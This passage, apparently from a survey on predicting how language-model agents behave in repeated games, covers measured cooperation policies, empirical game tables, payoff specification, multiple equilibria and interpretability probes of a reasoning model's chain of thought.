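Sampling error also affects the equilibrium results. Against Llama's estimated strategy, an opponent that always defects averages 2.72 in the long run, less than it would get by cooperating. But Pal and colleagues' intervals for Llama's probability of cooperating extend up to 0.40 after it is exploited and 0.69 after mutual defection. At those values, the opponent would average 3.14, more than it would get by cooperating, so the strategy would no longer be in equilibrium. More generally, a strategy that cooperates fully with its own copy must continue mutual cooperation with a probability of exactly 1, which no finite number of trials can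 establish.

Running more trials doesn't reduce errors caused by the choice of questions. The limit of T × d holds only if the estimates are accurate after every history. Claude's estimated probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation was 1, but when the question also included one particular earlier round, the measured rate was 0. Fifty thousand more trials of the question with only one round wouldn't have revealed this.

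The trials also all used the same text for each situation, so the intervals that Pal and colleagues give describe how a model responds to that exact prompt, not to a rephrased version.

### Working backwards from play

An observer who can't question an agent may still have a record of its games. Policies are observationally equivalent if they produce the same actions on every history seen so far, and the observer can't tell such policies apart from the record. The table shows the first five moves of six well-known strategies against three opponents. The last opponent plays defect, cooperate, defect, defect, whatever the other player does.

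| Strategy | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent always defects | Opponent plays D, C, D, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C C C | C C C C C | C C C C C |
| Always defect | D D D D D | D D D D D | D D D D D |
| Tit-for-tat | C C C C C | C D D D D | C D C D D |
| Grim trigger | C C C C C | C D D D D | C D D D D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C C C C C | C D C D C | C D D C D |
| Forgiver | C C C C C | C D C D C | C D C D C |

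Against a constant cooperator, five of the six strategies make the same moves however long the game lasts. Against a constant defector, two pairs of strategies still can't be told apart. The mixed opponent separates all six within five moves, so a well-chosen opponent can be more informative than a long record. The separation is this clean only because the six strategies are deterministic and are the only candidates.

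Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tried to identify the strategies language models used in ten-round games against each other. They ran the games with FAIRGAME, a program that builds prompts from settings such as payoffs, language and personality, and records every move. They trained classifiers on artificial games played with four known strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. In some of these games, 5 per cent of the moves were random errors. The best classifier, a neural network that reads the moves in order, identified the strategy in about 94 per cent of the artificial games that contained errors.

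That accuracy applies to players that use one of the four strategies. The classifier has no label for a model like GPT-5, which fell between two strategies in the direct test. To deal with this, Huynh and colleagues kept only games in which the classifier was more than 90 per cent confident. The results therefore describe games in which a model's play resembled one of the four strategies, and may leave out those in which it did something else.

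Within those games, win-stay lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5 per cent) and GPT-4o (34.1 per cent). Always cooperate was the most common for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7 per cent). Mistral Large had similar shares of tit-for-tat (29.9 per cent), always cooperate (26.1 per cent) and win-stay lose-shift (24.3 per cent).

These shares are hard to interpret because different strategies can produce the same choices (observational equivalence). Huynh and colleagues counted each game under every strategy it fitted. A game in which both players always cooperated, for example, counts towards tit-for-tat, always cooperate and win-stay lose-shift. Mistral's even split could mean that the model varies its strategy, or just that both players cooperated throughout many of its games.

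The choice of labelling method may reverse a result. According to the main text, Vietnamese prompts led to more unconditional defection than prompts in most other languages. According to the appendix, which appears to use only the classifier's labels, English prompts led to the most unconditional defection and Vietnamese prompts to the most unconditional cooperation. A forecaster would need to check the moves before relying on either ranking.

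Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, used tournaments instead. In the standard design, each tournament began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Every player faced every other player for a random number of rounds, and the models gave a reason before each move. Each tournament had five phases. To give successful strategies more copies in the next phase, they multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of the ratio of its average score to the overall average. With two copies, a strategy that scored 20 per cent above average would go to 2 × 1.2² = 2.88, which rounds to three, and one that scored less than half the average would disappear.

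Over seven tournaments and almost 32,000 decisions, Payne and Alloui-Cros found what they call strategic fingerprints. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this badly hurt their results, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the quickest to restore cooperation. The direct test of newer models gave partly similar results. Claude Sonnet 4 was also forgiving, and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never cooperated after exploiting another player, but GPT-4o never forgave a defection in that test.

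Such a fingerprint summarises behaviour against a particular mix of opponents. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament setting only once, so chance events in an early phase could have affected which strategies survived. The models saw up to twenty past moves, so, as Pal and colleagues point out, the average rates of cooperation after each outcome describe the games played and may not be the rule the model follows.

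Tournament rankings depend on the other players even when the policies are known exactly. Pal and colleagues computed a tournament between their five models after adding the instruction "Try to get more points than the other agent". Llama came first with a total of 6.88 points per round, compared with about 5.12 for each of the others, because it was the only model that cooperated with its own copy. Without the matches between copies, Llama would have come last.

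### Wording, language and model version

Observers often want to apply a measured policy to a slightly different prompt or a newer model. Pal and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt by adding one of nine sentences to their neutral description, without changing the rules or payoffs. The table gives the closest known strategy in each case.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
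|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forgiver | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger | Forgiver | Generous tit-for-tat |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger |
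| "Think about winning" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger | Grim trigger |
| "Play like a pro" | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
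| "Think about fair outcomes" | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint" | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

Some of these sentences are new instructions, so it is no surprise that a model told to exploit its opponent does so. The effect of "Maximize your own number of points" is more revealing, because the neutral prompt already said that the model's final reward was its total number of points. With it added, Claude went from cooperating in four of the five situations to cooperating in none, while GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation every time. Two copies of Claude with this sentence in their prompts would average 1 point per round instead of 3.

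The direction of the change was easy to guess, but its size was much less predictable. Under each of the four cooperative sentences, every model cooperated in all 50 trials of the opening round, and did the same after mutual cooperation and after mutual defection. Under the sentence about the other player's welfare, Gemini cooperated in 40 of 50 trials after its opponent exploited it, GPT-4o in 26, and the other three models in none.

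Multiplying all payoffs in a game by the same number doesn't change the incentives. But when Huynh and colleagues did this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o became more selfish with payoffs a tenth of the original size. Mistral Large tended to defect more as the payoffs grew.

They also translated a three-player game into Vietnamese. In each round, a player could pay 10 into a common pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and divided it equally among the three players, so a contribution always returned less to the contributor than it cost. When the prompt gave the models a cooperative personality, they contributed up to 29 percentage points more often in English than in Vietnamese. GPT-4o showed the largest gap and Mistral Large almost none. With a selfish personality, contributions were close to zero in both languages. The experiment had only six to ten runs per condition,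 so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain.

Differences between companies and model versions can be even larger. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and the company behind a model predicted its cooperation rate better than its size or generation did. The models were much more alike in games where the players want to coordinate, with success rates between 62 and 85 per cent. One model's results are therefore a better guide to another's in these coordination games than in games that test cooperation.

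The company that makes a model is still a poor guide to how a new version will behave. OpenAI's Mini models cooperated in 50.3 per cent of cases in the GPT-4o generation, 38.5 per cent in GPT-4.1 and 6.3 per cent in GPT-5. Cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 per cent in 2.5 and 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3. Payne and Alloui-Cros had found older OpenAI models cooperative and older Google models ruthless, which would have been a misleading guide to these newer ones.

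Some comparisons in the 25-model study are less reliable, because a cooperation rate depends on the opponents as well as on the policy. The nine largest models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, with one game per combination, while the sixteen smaller ones also played each other. Claude's small models cooperated 39 to 40 per cent of the time and its large ones 69 to 71.5 per cent, but this gap may come partly from the different opponents.

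Behaviour in a known last round has also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in the last of ten rounds when Pal and colleagues tested it. In the 25-model study, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54 per cent of games up to round nine but in no games in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 per cent of last rounds.

Similar sentences in a prompt can have opposite effects on two versions of a model. Pal and colleagues report that GPT-4, in the experiments by Akata's team, defected in every round when the prompt mentioned a probability of the game ending, however small. Given a similar sentence, GPT-4o cooperated in the first round of all fifty trials, even when the game had a 50% chance of ending after each round.

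## Writing an interaction down as a game

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players, actions and payoffs are given, but when AI agents deal with each other in ordinary business, an observer has to work them out. Suppose two hospitals, North and South, each use an AI agent to buy surgical gloves from the same supplier, which can deliver only 100 pallets a month. Every month the agents discuss by text how to divide the stock, and then each sends the supplier an order.

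*Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024) lists information as a component of a game, alongside players, actions and payoffs. If the players don't all act at once, the observer also has to specify the order of moves. In specifying each of these, the observer keeps only a little of what the agents wrote.

### Players

A player is a decision-maker with its own actions, information and payoffs. The two purchasing agents are separate players even if both run on the same language model, because they read different texts and work for different hospitals. The supplier is a third player if it sets its prices based on what it expects the hospitals to do. If it always follows a published price rule, the observer can treat the rule as part of the game.

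Ten copies of one model that each work for a different hospital are therefore ten players. If one hospital used all ten copies, one in each of its ten wards, they would share a payoff but not their information. The observer could then model them as a team, or as one player that doesn't know what it has done elsewhere. Game theory allows for players like this, and *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) includes two games with such players among its test cases.

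A forecast often depends more on whether the copies act independently. Suppose each of ten copies orders too much in 10 per cent of months. If their choices are independent, all ten avoid ordering too much in only 35 per cent of months (0.9¹⁰). If they all react to the same news in the same way, all ten avoid it in 90 per cent of months. In both cases, an average of one copy per month orders too much.

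Free text can also bring in people whom the game leaves out. If North's agent writes that it must first ask the head of procurement, she can change the result even though the two-player game doesn't include her.

### Actions

In the simplest model, each agent can either share, by ordering no more than 50 pallets, or over-order. The observer might use the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, with sharing as cooperation and over-ordering as defection. If both agents over-order, the supplier charges emergency prices and each gets a payoff of only 1.

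Whether an order counts as sharing or over-ordering depends on the limit the observer sets. If the limit is 55 pallets, to allow for rounding, an agent that orders 54 every month counts as fully cooperative, although the other hospital loses 48 pallets a year as a result. An offer to take 60 pallets this month and 40 the next may be fair to both sides, but the model records it as over-ordering followed by sharing. The model leaves out threats, questions and offers to swap gloves for masks.

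The observer can add more actions, but giving both players ten actions instead of two raises the number of ways ten rounds can go from about a million to 10²⁰. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* kept to two actions and allowed no messages, partly so that it could test each program on all 5,461 records of opponents' play that can arise in a short game with four players. It lists both restrictions among its limitations.

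The software that turns text into actions can also record actions the model never stated. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) correct the first version of their study of seven language models. They had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. Some models used all of these on hidden reasoning and returned no text, so the program recorded a default action.

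In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, empty answers were recorded as defection by default, and these defaults accounted for 78 per cent of the moves recorded for Kimi K2. The first version had described the model's defections as strategic and well timed. Across all seven models, cooperation had appeared to fall to 76 per cent as the game went on, but it stayed between 89 and 95 per cent when the empty answers were excluded.

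### Information and the order of moves

Each agent knows its own hospital's stock of gloves but not the other's. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) describes the usual way to model this. Each player has a private type, such as "nearly out of gloves", and the other players assign probabilities to the types it might have. They update these probabilities when they see how that player acts.

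In a text negotiation, the messages carry information. If South's agent writes "we're fine until Friday", it may be revealing its stock or bluffing. The observer can add a message such as "stock is high" to the list of actions, but this leaves out details that might make the claim convincing, such as a delivery date that North's agent could check.

The observer also has to model what the players know about the rules. In the first version of their study, Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared the models' cooperation with the equilibrium for players who know which round is last, which is to always defect. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts told the models only the current round number, so this equilibrium was the wrong comparison.

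The order of moves can decide who does better. Suppose the two hospitals share a delivery truck and must agree on a day. North prefers Monday and South prefers Thursday. If they agree, the hospital that gets its preferred day receives 3 and the other receives 2. If they don't, both receive 0. When they choose at the same time, there are three equilibria. They agree on Monday in one and on Thursday in another. In the third, each names its preferred day with a probability of 60 per cent, and they fail to agree 52 per cent of the time. If North chooses first and can't change its choice, it picks Monday, and South picks Monday too.

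A negotiation transcript shows the order of the messages, but an early message gives an advantage only if it is binding. If North writes "We have booked Monday" and the booking can't be cancelled, North is the first mover. Otherwise the message is only an opening offer. A model that records it as "propose Monday" in both cases omits this difference.

### Translating descriptions automatically

Language models can do some of the work of writing an interaction down as a game. Mensfelt and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 110 short descriptions of situations, such as two politicians competing in a campaign. Each description matched one of five standard two-player, two-action games. The models had to write the game as a program, with the prisoner's dilemma as a worked example.

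Almost all the programs were free of syntax errors, but many described the wrong game. When the text gave the payoffs as numbers, each model translated 86 per cent of the descriptions correctly. When it gave them only in words, such as "minor sentences", the share fell to 67 per cent for Claude and 68 per cent for GPT-4o, even though the payoffs only had to be in the right order. The worst results were for matching pennies, at 34 per cent for Claude and 30 per cent for GPT-4o. Mensfelt and colleagues suggest that some of these descriptions specified who wins without adding that the other player loses.

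Deng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could write 18 games with several moves as trees of decisions. Hidden information caused the most trouble. In 11 of the games, players can't observe everything that has happened, and GPT-4o initially got only two of these right even once in five attempts. When it first had to work out which situations a player can't tell apart, it got all 11 right at least once. It succeeded at least once in every game, but in all five attempts in only 11 of the 18. The largest game had 25 decision points, far fewer than even a short negotiation by text.

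These models date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. Both experiments also used descriptions of known games, so there was a correct answer, but a description of a real situation may fit several games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) matched 604 descriptions of strategic AI risks with six standard games, and each description fitted three of them on average. Two people also classified 30 scenarios that the project had written to fit one game each, and they agreed on 26. The ambiguity therefore seems to come mostly from real situations rather than the game types.

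### Payoff tables from simulation

If payoffs depend on long exchanges between language models, an observer can't derive the payoffs from the rules. Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, conclude that researchers have to run experiments because the models are too opaque for analytical methods. The usual approach is empirical game-theoretic analysis, which Michael Wellman, Karl Tuyls and Amy Greenwald have surveyed. For the two hospitals, it would work as follows.

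1. The observer lists the policies that the hospitals might use, such as different combinations of model and prompt.
2. They run every pair of policies many times, including each policy against itself. For ten policies, that is 55 pairs.
3. They average the payoffs for each pair and calculate the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one.
4. They treat the resulting table as a game in which each hospital chooses a policy, and look for its equilibria.

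The table is called an empirical game. The agents can write anything during the runs, so the observer doesn't have to reduce their messages to a short list of actions, but must still assign a number to each result.

Sampling error can change the equilibria. Suppose each hospital can tell its agent to be firm or accommodating. The table gives North's average payoffs, and South's are the same with the roles reversed. The measured values come from 30 runs per pair.

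| North's policy | True, South firm | True, South accommodating | Measured, South firm | Measured, South accommodating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm** | 1.50 | 2.80 | 1.62 | 2.75 |
| **Accommodating** | 1.60 | 3.00 | 1.48 | 3.05 |

In the true game, an accommodating agent does better than a firm one against either policy, so the only equilibrium is for both hospitals to choose accommodating agents. In the measured game, a firm agent does better against a firm agent, so both hospitals choosing firm agents is also an equilibrium. An observer might then warn the hospitals of a conflict in which each would earn half as much, although either hospital would in fact gain by switching to an accommodating agent.

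Ordinary sampling error can cause this mistake. If the payoff of a single run has a standard deviation of 1, each average over 30 runs has a standard error of 1/√30, or about 0.18, and every measured value in the table is within that distance of its true value. The difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.26, while the true difference against a firm agent is 0.10. The observer would therefore get the sign of the difference wrong about 35 per cent of the time. To reduce this to 5 per cent, they would need about 540 runs per pair.

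Experiments with language models are often much smaller. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculate that it would take at least 356 games per pair of models to reliably tell a true win rate of 57 per cent from an even contest. They had 10 to 18 per pair, so they drew no conclusions about individual pairs.

More runs also don't help with policies missing from the list. A pair of policies may be in equilibrium only because nobody has tested a third policy that would do better against them.

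### The game among deployers

An empirical game treats the choice of policy as the strategic decision. This fits agents with fixed policies, because people choose those policies before the agents meet. If North's agent over-orders in March, it is following a rule that someone at the hospital selected along with the model and the prompt. The people who deploy the agents can compare results and switch policies, as the players in Tennenholtz's program games can. An equilibrium of this game is a forecast of which policies people will deploy, but the observer still has to run the agents to forecast what they will then do.

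Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) studied such a choice for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each for every model and type of prompt. The models described the strategies in words, and GPT-4o turned them into programs that played matches of 1,000 rounds. The table gives the average payoff per round of GPT-4o's strategies for two types of prompt. With the "refine" prompt, the model criticised and rewrote each strategy before GPT-4o turned it into code.

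| Prompt and strategy | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Default, aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Default, cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| Refine, aggressive | 2.20 | 2.57 |
| Refine, cooperative | 2.53 | 2.99 |

With the default prompt, aggressive strategies do better against an aggressive opponent and cooperative strategies do better against a cooperative one, so mutual aggression and mutual cooperation are both equilibria. With the refine prompt, cooperative strategies do better against both kinds of opponent, so only mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The neutral strategies, which are not in the table, did about as well as the cooperative ones.

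Willis and colleagues then simulated populations of twelve players. In each step, everyone plays everyone else. The program then copies one player, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaces a player chosen at random. This repeats until all twelve have the same attitude.

Some populations started with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players. With GPT-4o's default strategies, 66 of 100 such populations ended up entirely aggressive, almost exactly the initial share of aggressive players. This is because, according to the payoff table, each attitude earns about 1.94 per round in the initial population, so none has an advantage. When populations started with four players of each attitude, only 14 per cent became aggressive.

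With the refine prompt, 49 per cent of the mostly aggressive populations still became entirely aggressive, although aggression was never the best reply. At the start, the aggressive players earned about 2.35 per round and the others about 2.66, so each of the others was only 13 per cent more likely to be copied. That is a small advantage in a population where chance plays a large part. An observer who relied on the equilibrium alone would have mispredicted about half of these populations.

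A follow-up, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, used newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) and games for larger groups. It simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. After each set of games, every user compared payoffs with one other user and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if they had earned more. The chance of copying was 50 per cent when payoffs were equal and rose to only 73 per cent when the other user's payoff was higher by the largest possible amount.

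The table gives results for three games. In the first, players pay into a common pool. In the second, they avoid a disaster if at least half of them contribute. In the third, they harvest a resource that can run out. Welfare runs from 0 for the worst possible total payoff to 100 for the best.

| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
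|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Avoiding a disaster | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

Selfish instructions took over in large groups even though nearly everyone ended up worse off. Small groups did better, probably because some of them consist entirely of collective users, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. If half of all users are collective, about 6 per cent of groups of four will be made up entirely of collective users, but practically no groups of 64 will be.

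The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and the study presents its results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast. The simulation also assumes that users can see how well others are doing, but two hospitals that never compare results might keep a bad pair of policies for years.

### What the payoffs are

Payoffs are the hardest part of a game to specify. In the game among deployers, the payoffs are those of the hospitals, which can report what they spent and when they ran short. But someone still has to decide how much money a postponed operation is worth, and whether the hospitals are in a prisoner's dilemma could depend on that figure.

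Even when the payoffs are known, a reader can mistake penalties for gains. In the prisoner's dilemma that Proverbio and colleagues used, the prompt presents the payoffs as penalties. Each player gets 6 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 10. A is therefore the better choice whatever the other player does, but someone who read the numbers as gains would conclude that B is always better.

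Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a similar error in their own work. In one of their games, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points. A player who challenges a claim gains 4 if it was a bluff and loses 2 if it was honest, so a challenge breaks even when one claim in three is a bluff.

In the equilibrium they computed, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and all others are honest, so players with a 1, 2 or 3 bluff two thirds of the time overall. The first version of the study gave a figure of 34 per cent for this group, based on payoffs that differed from those in the actual game. It also reported that the models' behaviour converged to that figure, a claim the authors have since withdrawn.

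An agent's own goals are even harder to identify. North's head of procurement may tell the agent to secure enough gloves at the lowest price, but the policy also reflects the model's training, which may have favoured polite agreement. Suppose North's agent has shared the stock every month with a South agent that also shares and would retaliate against over-ordering. The table lists three goals that would explain this behaviour under the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, and what each implies in two new situations.

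| Goal | So far | Known last month, South shares | South always over-orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest payoff for North | Share | Over-order | Over-order |
| Highest total for both hospitals | Share | Share | Share |
| Smallest difference between the hospitals | Share | Share | Over-order |

The record so far fits all three goals equally well, but the agent's behaviour in the two new situations would distinguish between them. Other explanations fit whatever the agent does. For example, if an agent gets the same payoff from every result, any behaviour is optimal for it, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell point out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000).

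Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what an agent wants if the agent may be irrational. Its behaviour depends both on what it wants and on how well it pursues it, and an observer can't see these separately. An agent that wants gloves and chooses well acts exactly like one that wants to avoid gloves and always makes the worst choice for that aim. They show that preferring simple explanations doesn't settle which is right, because some of the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one.

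An observer who only wants to predict the agent may not need its payoffs, because two explanations that imply the same action after every history also imply the same forecast. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested this with the bluffing game. They estimated each model's overall tendency to bluff as a single number and used it to predict choices they had set aside. These predictions were at least as good as those from every equilibrium they tried, including versions that allow for mistakes.

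Such an estimate may fail when the situation changes. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini bluffed with a low number 8 per cent of the time when the prompt presented the game as a story, and 65 to 67 per cent of the time when it gave only the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59 per cent of the time with every wording. The cause of the change is unclear, because each version had only ten games and only the story version used the word "bluff". Knowing the payoffs would not have helped predict the change, because they were the same in every version. Payoffs are more useful when the incentives change, for instance if the supplier doubles its deliveries and there are no past choices to learn from.

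### Many equilibria

Even a correct model of a repeated game usually has a great many equilibria. This follows from the folk theorem, a well-known version of which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986. Roughly, suppose the players can jointly reach a set of average payoffs that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Then some equilibrium produces those payoffs if the game is likely enough to continue after each round.

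In the hospitals' game, neither agent can hold the other's average below 1 per month. The theorem therefore allows North's average to be anything from just above 1 to just below 4.33, and South's can vary just as widely.

For example, both agents share for two months, North over-orders while South shares in the third, and then the pattern repeats. North averages 3.67 a month and South averages 2. If either agent departs from the pattern, both over-order from then on.

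South has the most reason to depart from the pattern in the second month, just before its sacrifice. Suppose the arrangement has a 5 per cent chance of ending each month. If South over-orders in the second month, it gets 5 at once and 1 in every later month, for an expected total of 24. If it keeps to the pattern, it expects about 40. North has even less reason to depart, so the pattern is an equilibrium, as is the same pattern with the roles reversed.

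Behaviour can therefore easily agree with the theory of repeated games. The high cooperation rate that Pechon-Elkins and Chun measured is compatible with an equilibrium, but a rate of zero would be too.

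## What a model's internal computation reveals about its policy

An agent's past choices usually fit many policies and goals, so an observer may hope to learn more by looking inside the model. A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, and anyone who has the weights can record all the numbers it computes along the way, which are called activations. A mid-sized model with 48 layers and 5,120 activations per layer produces about 246,000 of them for each token, but none is labeled with a meaning such as "the opponent defected last time".

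To help with a forecast, an account of these internals would have to supply three things:

- the features of the history that the policy uses, such as the last move, the number of defections so far or a particular word in a message
- what the model treats as a payoff, which could be the points in the prompt, the total for both players or something that its training rewarded
- what the model would do after histories that nobody has tested

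The weights determine the model's behaviour after every history, and an observer who has them can run the model to see what it does. An account of the model's internal computation is therefore useful only if it is shorter than a list of the model's responses to each history. For example, "This agent defects once it has concluded that the other player always defects" would, if true, cover millions of histories in one sentence.

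### A model's guesses about its opponent

The most detailed attempt at such an account for a repeated game is *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026). It studies DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The model played 50 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each 30 rounds long, against each of five fixed opponents: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a player that tosses a coin. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70 per cent chance of another round, but didn't name the game or the opponent's strategy.

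To follow the model's thinking, Tirapongprasert and colleagues used two probes.

1. They split the reasoning for each round into sentences.
2. After each sentence, they cut off the rest and made the model answer a multiple-choice question immediately. One question asked which of the five types the opponent was, and the other asked whether to cooperate or defect.
3. They read the probability of each answer letter from the model's output.

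They call the model's answer about the opponent its belief. That term is a little too strong, because the question lists the five candidates. A model that gives "tit-for-tat" a high probability when asked may not have been using that category before.

The table compares the model's answers before it starts reasoning with its answers after it finishes. The first two columns give the share of rounds in which the model identified the opponent correctly, and the last two give the probability of the best action.

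| Opponent | Identified, before | Identified, after | Best action, before | Best action, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defect | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Coin toss | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Reasoning seems to help against four opponents and hurt against tit-for-tat, where the probability of the best action falls from 0.71 to 0.35. There is a simpler way to read these numbers. Defection is the best action against the first three opponents, and cooperation is the best action against tit-for-tat. Before reasoning, the model would defect with a probability of about 0.3 against all four. After reasoning, it would defect with a probability of 0.83, 0.94, 0.87 and 0.65. Reasoning therefore makes the model defect more against everyone, which happens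 to be right in three cases out of four. (Against grim trigger, the best action is to cooperate until the first defection and to defect after it.)

The model's identification of its opponent still matters. In tit-for-tat rounds where it identified the opponent correctly, it tended to cooperate. It was wrong in almost half of all tit-for-tat rounds, and in 94.6 per cent of those cases it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then dropped it. In one example, the probability of tit-for-tat stayed close to 1 from about sentence 50 to sentence 67, when the model's reasoning returned to one of its own past defections. By sentence 75 that probability had fallen close to zero, and the probability of defecting was rising.

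These mistakes come partly from faulty reasoning and partly from ambiguous evidence. If the last ten rounds are all mutual defection, the record fits "always defect", grim trigger and tit-for-tat equally well. The model could test for tit-for-tat by cooperating once, since only tit-for-tat would cooperate in return. With a 70 per cent chance of continuing, restoring cooperation with a tit-for-tat player is worth 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average, while defecting for good is worth 3.3. But a model that has classified its opponent as "always defect" has no reason to try. The model's average probability of defecting against tit-for-tat rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten.

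### Which sentences matter

A model could write a page of reasoning that has no effect on its choice. To check for this, Tirapongprasert and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and ran the model over the remaining text. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much each removal changed the model's probabilities for the tokens in each later sentence. If P gives the probabilities with the sentence and Q those without it, the divergence is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all possible next tokens. It is zero if the removal doesn't change the probabilities. They counted two sentences as linked if the effect of one on the other was at least eight times the average for sentences equally far apart.

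In round 14 of a game against a constant cooperator, the model's first ten sentences repeated the prompt. In the eleventh, it wrote that the opponent had cooperated in almost all rounds. Removing that sentence changed the model's predictions for the later sentences, around sentence 34, where it settled on the opponent's type. Within about five more sentences, it had turned to defection.

The test provides only limited evidence of cause because it keeps the later sentences fixed. It doesn't show what the model would have written without the missing sentence, or whether it would have acted differently.

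In the probe readings, the answer about the opponent also settled before the choice of action. It reached its final value 29 per cent of the way through the reasoning against always defect and 88 per cent of the way through against tit-for-tat (both medians), while the choice of action settled at 98 per cent. For all five opponents, changes in the belief probe predicted later changes in the action probe better than the reverse. That fits a model that first identifies its opponent and then decides, but it would also fit a model in which a third factor changes the answer about the opponent first and the choice of action later.

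### The Jacobian lens

Both methods work with what the model writes or answers. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to look for ideas that never appear in the text. They credit the lens to Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (2026). It translates the activations in a middle layer into a list of words that the model is inclined to produce.

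A language model already performs such a translation at its last layer. It multiplies the final activations by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, and gets a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying that matrix directly to an earlier layer can give poor results, because earlier layers may encode the same information differently. The lens therefore converts the earlier activations first. Write h(ℓ, t) for the activations in layer ℓ at token t. The conversion matrix is

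J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over many prompts and all positions t′ ≥ t

Each entry of this matrix measures how much a small change in one number in layer ℓ changes one number in the final layer, at the same token or a later one. Multiplying h(ℓ, t) by J(ℓ) and then by the unembedding matrix gives the scores. For example, if raising one activation by 1 raises the score of "exploit" by 2 on average, and that activation is 3, it adds 6 to that score in the lens.

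The best-known result comes from round 17 of one game against tit-for-tat. The model first wrote that the opponent might be playing tit-for-tat, then that the opponent might be punishing or exploiting it, and finally defected. "Exploit" and related words appeared among the top candidates in the lens 605 tokens before the word appeared in the text, so an observer with the lens would have had an early hint of where the reasoning was going. The 605-token lead is from this single round, not an average.

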